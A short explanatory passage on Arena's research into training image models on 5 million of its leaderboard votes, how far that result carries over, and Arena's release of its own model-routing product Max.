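Arena's own research suggests that developers can learn its voters' tastes. In October 2026 it reported training image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with scores based on written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. Arena bases such leaderboards on people's votes, whereas an AI judge scored the text model in Singh and colleagues' experiment. The written criteria may have contributed to the gain, and the result may not apply to text.

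Arena now also has its own product in the competition. On October 12, 2026, it released a new version of Max, a system that chooses which model should handle a task, and advertised Max's performance on Agent Arena.
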